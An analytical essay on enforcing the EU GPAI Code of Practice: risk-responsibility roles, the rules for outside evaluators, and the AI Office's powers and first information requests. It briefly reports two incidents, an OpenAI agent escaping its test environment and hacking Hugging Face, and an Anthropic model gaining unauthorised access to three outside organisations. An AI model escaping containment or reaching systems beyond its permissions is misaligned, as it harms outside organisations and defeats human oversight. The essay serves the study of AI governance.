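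The Code and company practice overlap enough to compare measure by measure. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches the safety measures in the Code's third draft with excerpts from leading companies' published documents. This comparison can help show which measures are feasible, but not whether they are strict enough, because a company's promises are poor evidence of what it does and a common practice may still be unsafe.

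### A checklist for who is responsible

The European Commission has begun to publish more detailed readings of the Code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) came out on 28 October, more than fifteen months after the Code. It covers Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk, and includes a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

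That measure divides responsibility into four parts:

- oversight of how the company manages risk, for instance by a committee of the board;
- ownership of the risk, by executives who run research or products;
- support and monitoring, by an executive who does not run research or products;
- assurance that the system works, for instance by the head of internal audit.

A developer that assigns these roles as the Code describes is presumed to have met the measure, but the Code gives no presumption of conformity with the Act. The Commission's report interprets the measure by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, and compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It then turns the result into priorities and the checklist.

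The report gives companies a usable public interpretation of a vague duty, which many companies in the Bertelsmann study wanted. It does not bind courts, and it addresses the least contested part of the problem. In the hypothetical trial, both developers could complete the checklist and still disagree about whether the model had reached a dangerous level. The checklist would at least help the AI Office identify the executive who has to defend the decision.

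### Outside evaluators

The Code requires qualified outside evaluators to test a model before release, alongside the developer's own staff, with two exceptions. A developer can proceed without outside evaluators if it has searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also proceed without them if the model is no riskier than an earlier one that counts as safe. This second exception should rarely apply to the most capable new models, because they would have to score about the same as the older model, or lower, on the relevant tests.

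After release, developers must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. New York's hiring law has no such rule for audits.

As in New York, companies choose their own evaluators. The Code says an evaluator must not depend on the developer financially or operationally, which is hard to judge if the developer pays for the work. The AI Office is trying to define independence more precisely. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop where experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposed system for scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence. They suggested changes to the criteria, including those for financial and management independence.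 The resulting report, published in October, gives only the AI Office's current views. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office also asks for advice on "embedded" evaluations.

### What the AI Office can do and has done

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers of increasing strength. The AI Office can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of global annual turnover. However, the European Commission prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", discussions with developers about improving their practices, and to use its formal powers if the discussions are not enough.

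These dialogues may fix problems faster than a formal case would, but they could also let officials accept a company's threshold without outsiders knowing. Developers only have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Researchers would therefore have few documents in which to look for the kind of deference that Edelman found in court opinions.

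The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, all the companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, while only some developers of the most advanced models received questions on security. The Commission asked these developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine.

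The requests followed several security incidents. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In another, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

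In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests are some evidence that officials do not automatically defer to developers. No fine or forced withdrawal appears to have followed by early December.

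Officials have limited capacity to go further. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe's earlier, broader count was 40 people working on AI safety, out of 140 in the whole office. These officials have to check reports from several companies that each employ far more specialists, and a company can revise its framework faster than a small team can assess the previous version.

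The investigation also raises a legal question about when the duties begin. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts the companies' tests outside the AI Office's authority. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the answer may depend on how the law treats a test that accidentally spread into other organisations' systems. The Code commits developers to managing systemic risk during development too. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office could not enforce that commitment before release, and the public would have to rely on the companies to follow frameworks they can rewrite.
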